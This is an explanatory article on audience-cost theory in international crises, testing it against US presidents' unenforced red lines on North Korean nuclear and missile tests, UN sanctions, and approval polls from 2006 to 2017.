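# Audience costs and the low domestic price of unenforced US statements on North Korea

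## What is an audience cost, and when does theory predict one?

A well-known theory of international crises holds that leaders lose support at home when they publicly threaten another country and then fail to act. This loss is called an audience cost. US presidents from Bill Clinton to Donald Trump publicly told North Korea that its nuclear weapons, or its tests of them, were unacceptable, but it tested nuclear devices six times between 2006 and 2017. The presidents in office seem to have stayed about as popular as before, which is a puzzle for political science.

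A red line is a public declaration that a government will not accept a certain act, and a crossing is the act itself. An unenforced statement is a red line that the other side crossed without facing the consequence stated or implied. A red line is an explicit threat if it specifies the consequence, which the word "unacceptable" alone does not do.

### The price of the bluff and the price of the loss

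An audience cost is the support a leader loses at home for making a public threat and not carrying it out, beyond what the leader would have lost by never making it. If North Korea tests a bomb, some Americans may think worse of their president whatever he said beforehand, because the country now faces a more dangerous opponent. That loss comes from conceding the issue and is not part of the audience cost.

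The political scientist James Fearon established the idea in the field with *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In a passage quoted in Snyder and Borghard's *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), he distinguishes the cost of conceding the issue, which "is the same regardless of when concessions are made", from costs that build up during the crisis, which include audience costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a president would lose five points of approval if North Korea tested after he had said nothing, and eight points if it tested after he had promised to respond and then did not. His audience cost is three points. A pollster who measured only the eight-point drop would overstate it, and one who found no drop would still need to know how approval would have changed if the president had said nothing.

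Fearon returned to the problem in 2013, when Barack Obama was deciding whether to strike Syria over its use of chemical weapons. In *“Credibility” is not everything but it’s not nothing either* (2013), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, he argued that critics of the theory were wrong to treat public support for staying out of a war as proof that the leader suffered no audience cost from the earlier threat. For Fearon, the relevant question is whether the leader would rather never have made the threat than have made it and backed down. Voters can be relieved that a president did not fight and still think less of him for having threatened to.

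### Fearon's model

Fearon treated a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side tries to outlast the other. Two states want the same thing, such as territory or a change of policy. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down, or escalate, which means keeping the confrontation going in public. If either attacks, there is a war, and each state gets what it can expect from fighting. If one backs down, the other gets what both wanted, and the leader who backed down incurs an audience cost.

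An audience cost grows for as long as the confrontation lasts, because a leader who gives way after weeks of speeches and troop movements has more to explain than one who gives way on the first day. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, restates the mathematics of Fearon's model and notes that Fearon, for simplicity, had the cost rise linearly with time. He also notes that each leader knows his own cost of going to war but has only a rough idea of the other's, so neither can be sure at the outset whether the other would fight.

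Fearon drew two claims from this set-up. The first is that public threats give an opponent information about a leader's resolve. A leader who does not intend to fight risks an audience cost by making a threat, because the opponent may refuse to concede and he would then have to back down. Leaders who do intend to fight run no such risk, so threats come disproportionately from leaders who mean them. The second claim is that threats can lock a leader in. Someone who would not have gone to war over the issue at the start may later prefer war to the audience cost of backing down. If the opponent sees this in time, it gives way. If both leaders lock themselves in before either finds out that the other has, they fight a war that neither wanted at the start.

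Branislav Slantchev, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, distinguishes two ways a government can show that it is serious. It can sink costs, by spending money or effort that it will not get back however the crisis ends, or it can tie its hands, by accepting a penalty that it suffers only if it fails to carry out the threat. Audience costs tie hands, so a leader whose threat works suffers no penalty. This matters a great deal when looking for the penalty in the historical record.

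### When is a threat believable?

Take the moment at which the opponent has refused and the leader has to choose. Let *v* be the value of whatever is in dispute, *p* the chance of winning a war over it, and *c* the cost of fighting. War is then worth *pv − c* on average. Backing down is worth *−a*, where *a* is the audience cost. The leader carries out the threat if

*pv − c > −a*, which is the same as *a > c − pv*.

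An opponent who knows these values will believe the threat only when *a* is greater than *c − pv*.

Suppose *c* is 10 and *pv* is 4 (a 40 percent chance of winning a prize worth 10). Fighting is then worth −6, so the audience cost must exceed 6 for the leader to fight. If the audience cost is 3, the leader loses 3 by backing down and 6 by fighting. He backs down, and an opponent who can work this out ignores him from the start. If the audience cost is 8, he would fight, and an opponent who does not think the prize is worth a war concedes. These numbers are only illustrative, as nobody has measured the cost of a war and the anger of voters on the same scale.

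*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) presents the same logic in a short game. Leader A challenges or does nothing. If A challenges, Leader B concedes or resists, and if B resists, A stands firm or backs down. B's choice depends on what B expects A to do in that last move. Doing nothing earns A zero, while backing down earns A a payoff that reflects the reaction at home. A goes without the prize in both cases, so the difference between the two payoffs is the audience cost.

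The inequality implies that audience costs matter only for wars a leader would otherwise prefer to avoid. When *pv* is larger than *c*, the leader would fight anyway, so the threat is believable without them. The worse the war, the larger the audience cost has to be. If *c* rises from 10 to 100, as it might for a war against a state with nuclear weapons, *a* must exceed 96. A president could suffer a real and even painful domestic penalty for an empty threat against North Korea, and the threat could still have been unbelievable from the start. So the failure of US statements to stop the tests does not show that the domestic penalty was zero.

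Voters may also punish a leader for fighting. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, object that earlier work showed that audience costs exist but did not compare them with the political cost of war. Without that comparison, they argue, it is unclear whether democratic leaders' threats are credible. If a leader loses *b* in domestic support by going to war, the condition becomes *a* > *c − pv + b*. With *b* at 3, the threshold in the example rises from 6 to 9.

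The inequality assumes that the opponent knows the leader's cost of war. In Fearon's model the opponent does not know it, and a smaller audience cost can still make threats informative. If a leader who will not fight expects the opponent to give way with probability *q*, he gains from bluffing when *qv* is greater than *(1 − q)a*. With the prize still at 10 and *q* at 0.3, he gains only if the audience cost is below about 4.3. An audience cost of 5 would deter him from bluffing, although it would not be enough to make him fight if he had already made the threat. Audience costs in this middle range deter bluffs without committing anyone to fight. Because most bluffers stay silent, the opponent can infer from a threat that the leader is more likely to be willing to fight.

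Now suppose that the audience cost grows over time. War is worth −6 to each of two leaders, and the audience cost rises by 3 a week for one and by 2 a week for the other. After two weeks the first leader would rather fight than quit, while the second reaches that point only after three. If each knows the other's position, the second leader can see that the first will never quit once two weeks have passed, so he gains nothing by waiting and may as well concede at once. The leader whose audience cost rises faster therefore wins the prize without ever incurring that cost. Özyurt derives this result as a special case of the model.

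Fearon's best-known prediction is that the side with the stronger domestic audience in a crisis, such as a democracy, is always less likely to back down. He argued that once a crisis has begun, the observable balance of military power and interests has no direct effect on who backs down, because leaders took it into account when they decided to enter the crisis. The outcome depends instead on relative audience costs. Applied without qualification to a dispute between the United States and North Korea, this implies that Washington has the advantage.

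There are good reasons for the qualification. Özyurt changes one assumption by allowing that either leader may be stubborn and never back down, and finds that a fast-rising audience cost can then be a handicap. The side with less to lose from quitting is more likely to quit early, so if it stays in, it gains a reputation for stubbornness sooner. The handicap arises when the prize is worth little relative to the cost of attacking, or when stubbornness was likely to begin with. Others doubt that democracies have the stronger audiences. Weeks (2008) argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that the usual view underestimates how far domestic groups can hold nondemocratic leaders to account. When Tomz and his students asked British members of parliament in 2006 which kind of leader was more likely to lose power after backing down, 46 percent chose the democrat, 32 percent chose the dictator, and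 the rest saw no difference. Some MPs pointed out that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with and depends on looking strong.

### Why would citizens punish a bluff?

The model assumes that the public will punish the leader. Snyder and Borghard report that Fearon justified this assumption with a historical norm, in which publics seem to punish a leader more for sending troops and then conceding than for conceding outright. Later researchers have looked for the motives behind this norm.

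One motive is national reputation. Citizens may think that a broken threat harms them by making the country's next threat less believable. Honour is a related but separate motive. People may feel humiliated when their country says it will act and does not, whether or not any foreign government draws a lesson from it. Both motives produce an inconsistency cost, the part of the penalty that citizens impose for the gap between a leader's words and deeds.

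Leaders can also lose approval for seeming incompetent. Smith (1998), in *International Crises and Domestic Politics*, assumes that a leader's ability affects how crises turn out, so voters can treat the outcome as a sign of the leader's quality. A president who threatens and fails looks like a poor judge of what he could achieve. Approval lost because a leader did not get the outcome the public wanted or expected can be called an incompetence cost, and it depends heavily on what the public wanted. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, applies this to the Trump administration, arguing that if large majorities of Americans would rather have no conflict with a nuclear-armed North Korea, a president who backs away from one has not failed them. Any penalty would then have to come from inconsistency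 alone.

It might also be in voters' own interest to commit in advance to punishing empty threats, because that would make their leader's threats credible abroad. But the commitment is hard to keep, because once a threat has failed, voters who dislike the war have good reason to forgive a leader who stayed out of it.

Tomz sets out two alternatives to the view that the public penalizes leaders who back down. In one, the audience cost is about zero, because citizens understand that bluffing is sometimes sensible or care only how the crisis ended. In the other, the public might reward a leader for having tried before giving up, which would turn the cost into a benefit. Theory alone cannot show which of the three views is right, and the answer may vary with the issue.

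### What the theory needs

A penalty can arise and affect an opponent only if several conditions hold together, one of which is that the leader has made a threat clear enough to break. Snyder and Borghard observe that if a leader warns only of some unspecified consequence at some unspecified time, the public cannot identify any inconsistency between the leader's words and actions. They also cite a 1997 article in which Fearon accepted that leaders often make ambiguous threats and later back down, behaviour that his signalling model does not produce in equilibrium.

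How much this matters for North Korea depends on what counts as a threat. Fearon's definition in The Monkey Cage covers threats "implicit or explicit". On that reading, a president who calls a nuclear test unacceptable has made a threat of some kind, and he backs down if he then accepts a test. On a stricter reading he made no promise, so the theory would predict no penalty. The stricter reading protects the theory, but it leaves much of what leaders say in real crises outside it.

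Audience costs also require an attentive public, which Gartzke and Lupu call a very strong assumption in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*. Most people know little about foreign policy, and the media may not report a leader's commitment, or may report it badly. Voters can't resent a leader for abandoning a threat they never heard about. Even attentive citizens have to care about the broken commitment separately from the policy. If hawks are angry because they wanted a strike, and would have been equally angry had the president said nothing, their anger is a reaction to the policy and not an audience cost.

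The opponent must also know that the leader faces a penalty and believe that the penalty is large. Snyder and Borghard doubt that authoritarian governments see democratic politics in the way the model requires. This condition affects only whether a threat works abroad. A president could lose support at home for a broken threat even if the government in Pyongyang never understood that risk.

### The selection problem

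Schultz (2001), in *Looking for Audience Costs*, explains why studying what happened to leaders who made threats and backed down is a poor test of audience costs. A researcher can observe an audience cost only when a leader incurs it, and the larger the cost leaders expect, the less willing they are to risk it. The cases in which the public would have been harshest are therefore mostly missing from the record.

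Schultz showed with a formal model and computer simulations that observed cases understate both the average audience cost and the difference between regimes. In an invented example, four democratic leaders would lose 2, 4, 6 and 8 points of approval for an empty threat, an average of 5. Four autocrats would lose the equivalent of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, an average of 2.5. If nobody bluffs when the loss would be 5 points or more, a historian will find only two democrats who bluffed, with an average loss of 3, and all four autocrats. The average loss is 3.75 for all eight leaders but about 2.7 for the six who bluffed, and the gap between democrats and autocrats shrinks from 2.5 to 0.5.

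This makes a small observed penalty hard to interpret. We would see one if audience costs were small everywhere, but also if they were large enough to deter most leaders from making empty threats. Snyder and Borghard accept that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but argue that they do so because bluffing is bad policy, which a prudent leader would avoid even if no voter noticed. If they are right, the bluffs leaders avoid are not evidence of a large hidden penalty.

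Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. Schultz proposed tracing the decisions made in individual crises to see whether fear of the public shaped them. Gartzke and Lupu are sceptical, since a leader who planned to use public opinion as leverage would be unlikely to write the plan down, and historians cannot easily trace threats that nobody made. *Detecting Audience Costs in International Disputes* fits a statistical model of leaders' choices to crisis data to estimate the costs they avoided as well as those they incurred. It finds audience costs in various kinds of regime, larger ones in democracies, and some so large that leaders might prefer war to concessions. These estimates depend on how well the model describes leaders' choices, because the avoided costs are not in the data. Survey experiments assign the empty threat at random, so leaders' caution does not affect which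 cases people judge.

The North Korean statements avoid part of the selection problem. Under different administrations, presidents spoke and North Korea repeatedly went ahead anyway, so a penalty could have been observed. Selection could still have affected the wording. A president who feared being caught out could condemn a test in advance without saying what he would do about it, and a small penalty for such a statement would reveal little about the penalty for breaking an explicit promise to use force.

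## What did US presidents say about North Korean weapons, and what followed?

The table below lists the six main red lines that Bill Clinton, George W. Bush, Barack Obama and Donald Trump drew for North Korea between 1993 and 2017. North Korea crossed all six, though nobody can say exactly when it crossed Clinton's. Dates of tests and launches are in Korean time, so some are a day later than in Washington.

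| Statement | Words | Consequence named | What North Korea did | How Washington responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 7 November 1993 | "North Korea cannot be allowed to develop a nuclear bomb." | None | May already have had a bomb, as the US defence secretary admitted a month later | Negotiated a freeze on plutonium production in 1994 |
| Bush, 23 May 2003 | "We will not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea." | None for having the weapons; undefined "tougher measures" for escalation | Tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006 | Obtained UN sanctions and continued multilateral talks |
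| Bush, 29 June 2006 | "launching the missile is unacceptable" | None | Fired seven missiles on 5 July 2006 | Obtained a UN resolution against missile trade with North Korea |
| Obama, 5 April 2009 | "Violations must be punished." | Punishment of an unstated kind | Tested nuclear devices on 25 May 2009, 12 February 2013, 6 January 2016 and 9 September 2016 | Obtained tighter UN sanctions after each test |
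| Trump, as president-elect, early January 2017 | "It won't happen!" | None | Tested intercontinental missiles on 4 July, 28 July and 29 November 2017 | Obtained tighter UN sanctions |
| Trump, 8 August 2017 | "fire and fury" | Overwhelming force | Threatened the US territory of Guam within days; tested its sixth nuclear device on 3 September 2017 | Obtained tighter UN sanctions, repeated the threat, used no force |

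### Clinton, 1993–1994

In a television interview, the journalist Tim Russert asked Clinton whether he would allow North Korea to build a nuclear bomb, and Clinton gave the answer in the table. Russert then asked whether a pre-emptive strike was an option, as when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, but Clinton declined to discuss specific options (*Interview With Timothy Russert and Tom Brokaw on "Meet the Press"*, Public Papers of the Presidents, 1993). Sixteen days later, after meeting the South Korean president, Clinton was slightly more forthcoming. He said that if North Korea kept its nuclear option, it risked "the increased opposition of the entire international community" (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1993).

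The line may have been out of date when he drew it. On 12 December 1993 Defence Secretary Les Aspin admitted that the North might already have a weapon, according to a speaker at a symposium the Heritage Foundation published as *The U.S. Response to Possible North Korean Aggression*.

In June 1994 the Clinton administration considered sanctions and a strike on the reactor at Yongbyon, the North's main nuclear site. It chose to negotiate after former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang. Under the agreement that October, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The freeze delayed the North Korean bomb that Clinton had said he would not allow, but it left open whether the North already had one.

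### Bush, 2003–2006

The freeze collapsed under Bush. According to *Nuclear Weapons in North Korea* (2003), by the US government broadcaster VOA, North Korea admitted in October 2002 to a secret uranium enrichment programme. It then expelled international inspectors in December, announced in January that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted a reactor at Yongbyon in February.

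On 14 May 2003 Bush and the South Korean president, Roh Moo-hyun, declared that they would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea. In the White House's *Joint Statement Between the United States of America and the Republic of Korea* (2003), they committed themselves to peaceful means and said only that they might have to consider "further steps" if the threat grew. Bush used almost the same words on 23 May beside the Japanese prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi, and again with Roh in Bangkok that October, as Stearns (2003) reported in *Bush North Korea*. In *Can Trump Enforce His Red Line on North Korea?* (2017), James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, quotes a further warning from 2005.

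The news conference of 23 May shows how little Bush had committed himself to doing. According to the transcript in the Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi of Japan* (2003), he said further escalation would require tougher measures "from the intelligence community", which may be a slip for "international community". Koizumi spoke only of tougher measures. A Reuters reporter pointed out that North Korea already had the weapons Bush said he would not tolerate, and asked when he would increase the pressure. Bush replied that China had joined the talks and that Japan and South Korea might follow. The CIA believed at the time that the North had one or two weapons, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Bush, Japanese P.M. send N. Korea warning*, so Bush, like Clinton, had forbidden something that had probably already happened.

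In June 2006 the line was much easier to check, because North Korea was preparing to launch a long-range missile. At another appearance with Koizumi, Bush called a launch unacceptable, but Koizumi was the one who raised the possibility of a penalty. He said that a launch would bring "various pressures" and that it would be best not to discuss which ones (White House, *President Bush and Japanese Prime Minister Koizumi Participate in a Joint Press Availability*, 2006).

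North Korea launched missiles six days later, on 4 July, Washington time. Bush said that the launches had further isolated the North. The Washington Times (2006) called his language more subdued than the week before. The White House rejected direct talks. Bush also telephoned the leaders of Russia and China, who at first opposed sanctions, according to another Washington Times report (2006). On 15 July the Security Council passed Resolution 1695, telling states to stop missile-related trade with North Korea.

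The first nuclear test came three months later. Bush said that he and the leaders of China, South Korea, Russia and Japan all found it unacceptable. In the White House's *President Bush's Statement on North Korea Nuclear Test* (2006), he also drew a new line, warning that the United States would hold the North "fully accountable" if it transferred nuclear weapons or material to anyone else. He told ABC News that a transfer would bring "a grave consequence" but would not say what, according to AP's *Bush warns N. Korea*.

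Two days after the test, a reporter slightly misquoted Bush's 2003 statement to him and asked what he now had to say to Americans and the rest of the world. Bush answered, "That statement still stands", according to the White House's *Press Conference by the President* (2006). He said the difference was that other countries were now saying the same thing. He wanted a Security Council resolution against North Korea's weapons trade and finances, and more cooperation with allies on missile defence. When another reporter asked what the red line was now, he talked about diplomacy.

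In press conference excerpts in the Acronym Institute's *President Bush press conference on the North Korea nuclear test* (2006), a reporter asked whether the government risked looking "feckless" by issuing warnings that North Korea and Iran ignored. Bush called the question fair and said that clear goals helped to rally other governments. Asked whether he was ready to live with a nuclear North Korea, he said "No", but he also said that a president must try every diplomatic measure before using the military, and that diplomacy had not run its course. He was now treating the 2003 statement as a goal with no deadline. On 14 October, in *The President's Radio Address*, he promised "real consequences" if North Korea continued on its path. He had already called the test unacceptable, but he tied the consequences to what North Korea did next.

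### Obama, 2009–2016

Obama made his best-known statement on North Korean weapons in Prague on 5 April 2009, hours after North Korea launched a long-range rocket. He said that rules must be binding and words must mean something. Seven weeks later North Korea conducted its second nuclear test, and the Security Council then tightened its sanctions.

On 29 February 2012, North Korea agreed with the Obama administration to stop nuclear and long-range missile tests in return for food aid. Sixteen days later, as Acton recounts, it announced a satellite launch that the United States considered a disguised missile test, and the deal collapsed. North Korea conducted its third nuclear test in February 2013 and two more in 2016. After the fifth, Obama said that the United States would never accept North Korea as a nuclear state, which was close to what Bush had said in 2003.

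### Trump, 2017

In early January 2017, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, announced that his country was close to testing an intercontinental ballistic missile. Trump, then president-elect, replied on Twitter that North Korea claimed to be in the final stages of developing a nuclear weapon that could reach parts of the United States, and that this would not happen.

Acton noted that Trump's tweet, read literally, promised to prevent a capability and not necessarily the test that Kim had announced. He wrote that the tweet might still come to be seen as a red line, whatever Trump had meant, and that much would depend on whether Trump repeated it.

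North Korea made the distinction less important over the following year. It tested intercontinental missiles twice in July, and the one it launched in November appeared able to reach the whole US mainland. Kim then declared his nuclear force complete. Outside experts doubted that the warheads would survive re-entry into the atmosphere, so it is hard to say when North Korea acquired the weapon Trump had said it would not.

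In August 2017, Trump warned North Korea to make no more threats against the United States, or it would meet "fire and fury" on a scale the world had never seen. Taken literally, this ruled out verbal threats, and North Korea made one within days by announcing a plan to fire missiles into the sea near Guam. Its nuclear test on 3 September was not a verbal threat, though many people would have understood the warning to cover it. Trump did not attack, but he told the UN General Assembly later that month that the United States would totally destroy North Korea if forced to defend itself or its allies.

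### How explicit were the statements?

Altman and Miller (2017) note in *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation* that a red line against nuclear weapons can carry a threat of either sanctions or force.

Of the six statements in the table, only "fire and fury" is an explicit threat, though it is a figure of speech. The other five are general declarations that leave the response open. Counting repeated statements would add only to the general group, since Bush used his 2003 wording, or something very close to it, at least four times by 2005.

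Presidents have been clearer about the use of nuclear weapons. Visiting the border between the two Koreas in July 1993, Clinton said that if North Korea ever used them "it would be the end of their country", in remarks archived online by the American Presidency Project. In April 2023, Joe Biden warned that a nuclear attack on the United States or its allies would end the regime that launched it. With these two warnings and Bush's 2006 warning about transfers, the total is nine statements, three explicit and six general.

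The count depends partly on judgement. Obama said that violations must be punished, and if "punished" is enough to name a consequence, the split becomes four and five. Clinton's remark about international opposition also named a consequence of sorts, but it was so mild that it is better to treat it as part of his general declaration.

North Korea crossed the lines set by all five general declarations in the table. It has never used a nuclear weapon, so it has not crossed the explicit lines that Clinton and Biden drew. A nuclear attack would be suicidal for North Korea whatever an American president said, so this does not show that explicit threats work better. But presidents stated consequences most plainly for an act North Korea had little reason to commit, and were vague about the building and testing it was already doing.

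The statements also differ in what they ruled out. Clinton and Bush (in 2003) ruled out developing or having a bomb, which a government can do in secret. A missile launch or nuclear test happens on a known day, so everyone, including voters, can see that North Korea has done what a president ruled out.

### What did Washington do after each crossing?

After each of North Korea's six nuclear tests, the United States went to the UN Security Council, which passed a new resolution with additional sanctions.

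| Nuclear test | Resolution | Days after the test | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718 | 5 | Bans on supplying heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874 | 18 | Wider arms embargo and a call for cargo inspections |
| 12 February 2013 | 2094 | 23 | Restrictions on banking and on moving bulk cash |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270 | 56 | Inspection of all cargo, limits on mineral exports |
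| 9 September 2016 | 2321 | 82 | Annual cap on coal exports |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375 | 8 | Ban on textile exports, cap on refined oil imports |

The Council also acted on long-range launches in 2006, in early 2013 and twice in the second half of 2017. By the time Trump and Kim met in Hanoi in 2019, there were 11 resolutions against North Korea, according to Croucher (2026), *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea's Little Rocket Man*, an opinion article in Newsweek. The pattern broke in 2022, when North Korea resumed intercontinental missile tests and China and Russia vetoed a US draft for further sanctions in May.

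"Unenforced" here means that the United States did not secure the outcome its presidents had declared and did not use force, not that nothing happened.

Obama has the best claim to have kept his word. He said that violations must be punished, and sanctions are a punishment, even if they failed to prevent the next test. Bush could make a similar case for June 2006, when he called a launch unacceptable without saying what would follow, because a UN resolution did follow. The case is weaker for Clinton in November 1993, Bush in 2003 and Trump in January 2017. Each said that something would not happen or would not be tolerated, and sanctions could not make that true once North Korea had the weapons.

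Force had also become less likely well before the first test. In a joint statement at the six-party talks in September 2005, North Korea committed to abandoning its nuclear weapons and the United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking. Bush repeated that assurance in his opening remarks at a news conference on 11 October 2006, two days after the test, while keeping the red line in place and reserving "all options" to defend US allies and interests.

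### The position in late 2026

North Korea has not tested a nuclear device since September 2017. Trump met Kim three times in 2018 and 2019. Croucher recounts that in Hanoi, Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear plants at Yongbyon in return for relief from the economic sanctions in five of the UN resolutions. Trump thought this amounted to lifting all the sanctions, pointed to nuclear sites elsewhere, and walked out.

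In his second term Trump has sometimes spoken as though North Korea's arsenal were an established fact. Before a tour of Asia in 2025 he described the country as "sort of a nuclear power", according to an AFP report in Hong Kong's *The Standard* (2026). He received no reply to his offer of a meeting. In August 2026 he said he expected to see Kim before the end of the year, after the Wall Street Journal reported that he wanted new talks on denuclearization, according to CBS News' *Trump says he expects to meet again with North Korea's Kim Jong Un this year* (2026).

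The meeting with Kim did not take place when Trump returned to Asia in November. State media showed Kim at a ski resort, on the sacred Mount Paektu and at a naval university while Trump attended summits in the region. Trump said afterwards that there had been too many meetings to fit one in, and that he and Kim would meet at some point. Analysts who spoke to AFP doubted that either side had prepared seriously, and thought Pyongyang was unlikely to respond unless Washington moved towards recognizing it as a nuclear-armed state.

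Days later Kim toured plants that produce nuclear material and called for more weapons, the Associated Press reported in *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons after ignoring Trump's overture* (PBS News, 2026).

Washington has softened its terms for starting talks more clearly than its stated goal. It offers to talk without preconditions, but on 30 October 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio joined South Korea and Japan in reaffirming the goal of complete denuclearization. Two weeks later he said that Kim was not an expansionist and wanted his regime to survive, a milder description than he gave as a senator. South Korea's unification minister had said in July that Seoul no longer required progress on denuclearization before talks, although a nuclear-free peninsula remained its ultimate aim. Croucher proposes that the United States go further and treat complete denuclearization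 as a distant goal while it negotiates a verified freeze.

In 2003, the CIA suspected that North Korea had one or two nuclear weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which Croucher cites, estimates that it had about 60 assembled warheads in 2026. SIPRI thinks that North Korea has enough fissile material for at least 30 more and that production is speeding up. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said in January that the North was producing enough material for up to 20 weapons a year.

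All such figures are uncertain because International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors have not worked in the country since April 2009. The agency now relies on satellite images and photographs North Korea publishes, and in September 2026 it used them to identify a second uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon.

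## Did presidents lose approval, votes or standing when North Korea tested?

The president's approval rating barely moved in polls taken around North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and its latest in 2017. This fits the claim that unenforced red lines do presidents little political harm at home, but does not prove it, because polls can miss a loss of two or three points and other news can hide a larger one.

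### What a before-and-after comparison can show

The simplest check is to compare a president's approval in the last poll before a test with the first poll after it. Both polls should come from the same pollster, because pollsters word their questions and choose their respondents differently. In early October 2006, for example, Newsweek put George W. Bush's approval at 33 percent, while ABC News and the Washington Post put it at 39 percent.

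Most national polls have samples of about 1,000 people, which gives a margin of error of about three points. The change between two such polls has a margin of about 4.2 points, because the two margins combine as √(3² + 3²). A single pair of polls could therefore show no change, or even a gain, when a president had lost three points.

Polls taken around the missile launches of July 2006 show that a single before-and-after pair can mislead. Bush had called a launch unacceptable the week before. Fox News (2006) reported that his approval fell from 41 to 36 percent in two weeks. But Gallup's *Key Election Indicators* (2006) shows him rising from 37 percent in late June to 40 percent on 6–9 July, and the ABC/Post series shows him rising from 38 to 40 percent by early August. The three changes average zero. Fox's pollster, John Gorman, pointed out that Bush had enjoyed a bounce in June after US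 forces killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, so the fall in the Fox poll may have been the bounce wearing off.

Even a perfect poll would not isolate the audience cost, since nobody knows how approval would have moved had the president said nothing. The observed change also includes voters' reactions to the new danger and to other news. It may include a rally effect, the tendency of voters to support their leader in a foreign crisis. If a rally after a test gained Bush three points and his earlier words lost him three, the polls would show no change.

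So these comparisons measure the net damage, which is still useful to know because it is the damage a president suffers.

### The first nuclear test, October 2006

North Korea's first nuclear test took place on the evening of 8 October 2006, Washington time, and two pollsters finished surveys that day. *Bush Job Approval at 37%* (Carroll 2006) reports Gallup's survey of 1,007 adults, and *A Deep Deficit for the Republicans Reflects a Beleaguered President* (ABC News 2006) reports the ABC/Post survey of 1,204 adults. Both have a margin of error of three points. MIT's *G.W. Bush Job Ratings* reproduces the NBC News/Wall Street Journal series. Media Matters (2006), a group that monitors the press, gives CNN's last approval reading before the test. *Bush Approval* (2006), from Political Arithmetik, a blog that followed Bush's ratings, lists several polls from two weeks after the test.

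| Pollster | Last poll before the test | First poll after the test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 37% (6–8 October) | 37% (9–12 October) | 0 |
| ABC News and Washington Post | 39% (5–8 October) | 37% (19–22 October) | −2 |
| NBC News and Wall Street Journal | 39% (2 October) | 38% (16 October) | −1 |
| CNN | 39% (30 September–2 October) | 39% (20–22 October) | 0 |
| Newsweek | 33% (published by 7 October) | 35% (19–20 October) | +2 |

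Political Arithmetik judged Newsweek's 33 percent implausibly low, so it is safer to leave that pair out. The other four pairs show an average fall of 0.75 points. If every poll had a margin of error of three points, the margin on that average is about 2.1, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss of nearly three points to a gain of a little over one. With Newsweek included, the average fall is 0.2 points. Bush's approval did not collapse, but he may have suffered a small penalty.

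The nearest thing to a measured loss is in Political Arithmetik's running average of all polls, which put Bush at 38 percent on 10 October, 37.2 on the 13th, 35.8 on the 17th and 36.2 on the 23rd. Just before the test, Political Arithmetik had estimated that he was losing about one point every 16 days. At that rate he would have been at about 37.2 percent on 23 October, about one point higher than he was. The test may explain the difference. It is equally possible that the decline had already sped up, which would make the low Newsweek poll an early sign of it, or that the average was a little off.

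Most of Bush's loss of approval that autumn came before the test. His approval in Gallup's polls fell from 44 percent in mid-September to 37 percent on 6–8 October, and in both the CNN and NBC polls it fell from 42 to 39 percent. Gallup (2006) calculated that he averaged 40 percent over the summer and 36 percent from October to mid-December. Comparing only those averages makes the four-point loss seem to start with the test, but he was already at 37 percent when it happened.

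The war in Iraq was the main rival influence on voters. Carroll reports that approval of Bush's handling of Iraq had fallen to 30 percent, from 36 percent in August, and in the ABC/Post poll a record 63 percent said the war had not been worth fighting. Mark Foley, a Republican congressman, also resigned that autumn over sexually explicit messages to teenage assistants in the House. Pew Research Center was interviewing voters when the story broke, and its *Congressional Race Unchanged After Foley's Resignation* found a 13-point Democratic lead both before and after. Voters had largely made up their minds by then, and the heavily covered scandal did not shift them either.

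Bush's approval among registered voters then recovered from 37 percent in early October to 41 percent on 1–4 November, according to Pew Research Center. His lowest Gallup rating that autumn was 33 percent, in November, after his party had lost the midterm elections (Gallup 2006).

### Obama's four tests, 2009–2016

The evidence on Barack Obama is coarser, because it consists of general approval levels rather than pairs of polls taken a few days apart. His approval was in the low to mid 60s when North Korea tested in May 2009, and about 60 a month later. He was in his first months in office, when most presidents are popular, and the recession dominated the news. The February 2013 test came the night before his State of the Union address. His approval was around 50 percent that month and slipped in the spring, as a boost from his re-election faded and automatic budget cuts took effect. It was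 in the high 40s when North Korea tested in January 2016 and a little above 50 by the fifth test that September.

Pollsters tracked Obama's approval daily, so a fall of five points or more within days of a test would have been hard to miss, though a fall of two points would have been easy to miss. The most useful evidence is from 2016, when North Korea tested twice and Obama still ended the year more popular than he began it, probably because of a stronger economy and an ugly campaign to succeed him.

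### Trump's year of threats, 2017

Donald Trump drew both of his red lines in 2017, the second when he threatened "fire and fury" in August. That year North Korea tested three intercontinental missiles and its sixth nuclear device. Washington Post-ABC News (2017) lists Trump's ratings from April to September, the last from a poll of 1,002 adults on 18–21 September with a margin of error of 3.5 points. WSLS, a television station in Virginia, reported the NBC/Wall Street Journal figures. Quinnipiac University Poll (2018) gives his ratings around the last missile test, dated by when each poll was released.

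| Crossing in 2017 | Pollster | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile test, 4 July | Washington Post-ABC News | 42% (April) | 36% (mid-July) | −6 |
| Missile test, 28 July | Washington Post-ABC News | 36% (mid-July) | 37% (August) | +1 |
| Nuclear test, 3 September | Washington Post-ABC News | 37% (August) | 39% (18–21 September) | +2 |
| Nuclear test, 3 September | NBC News and Wall Street Journal | 40% (August) | 43% (September) | +3 |
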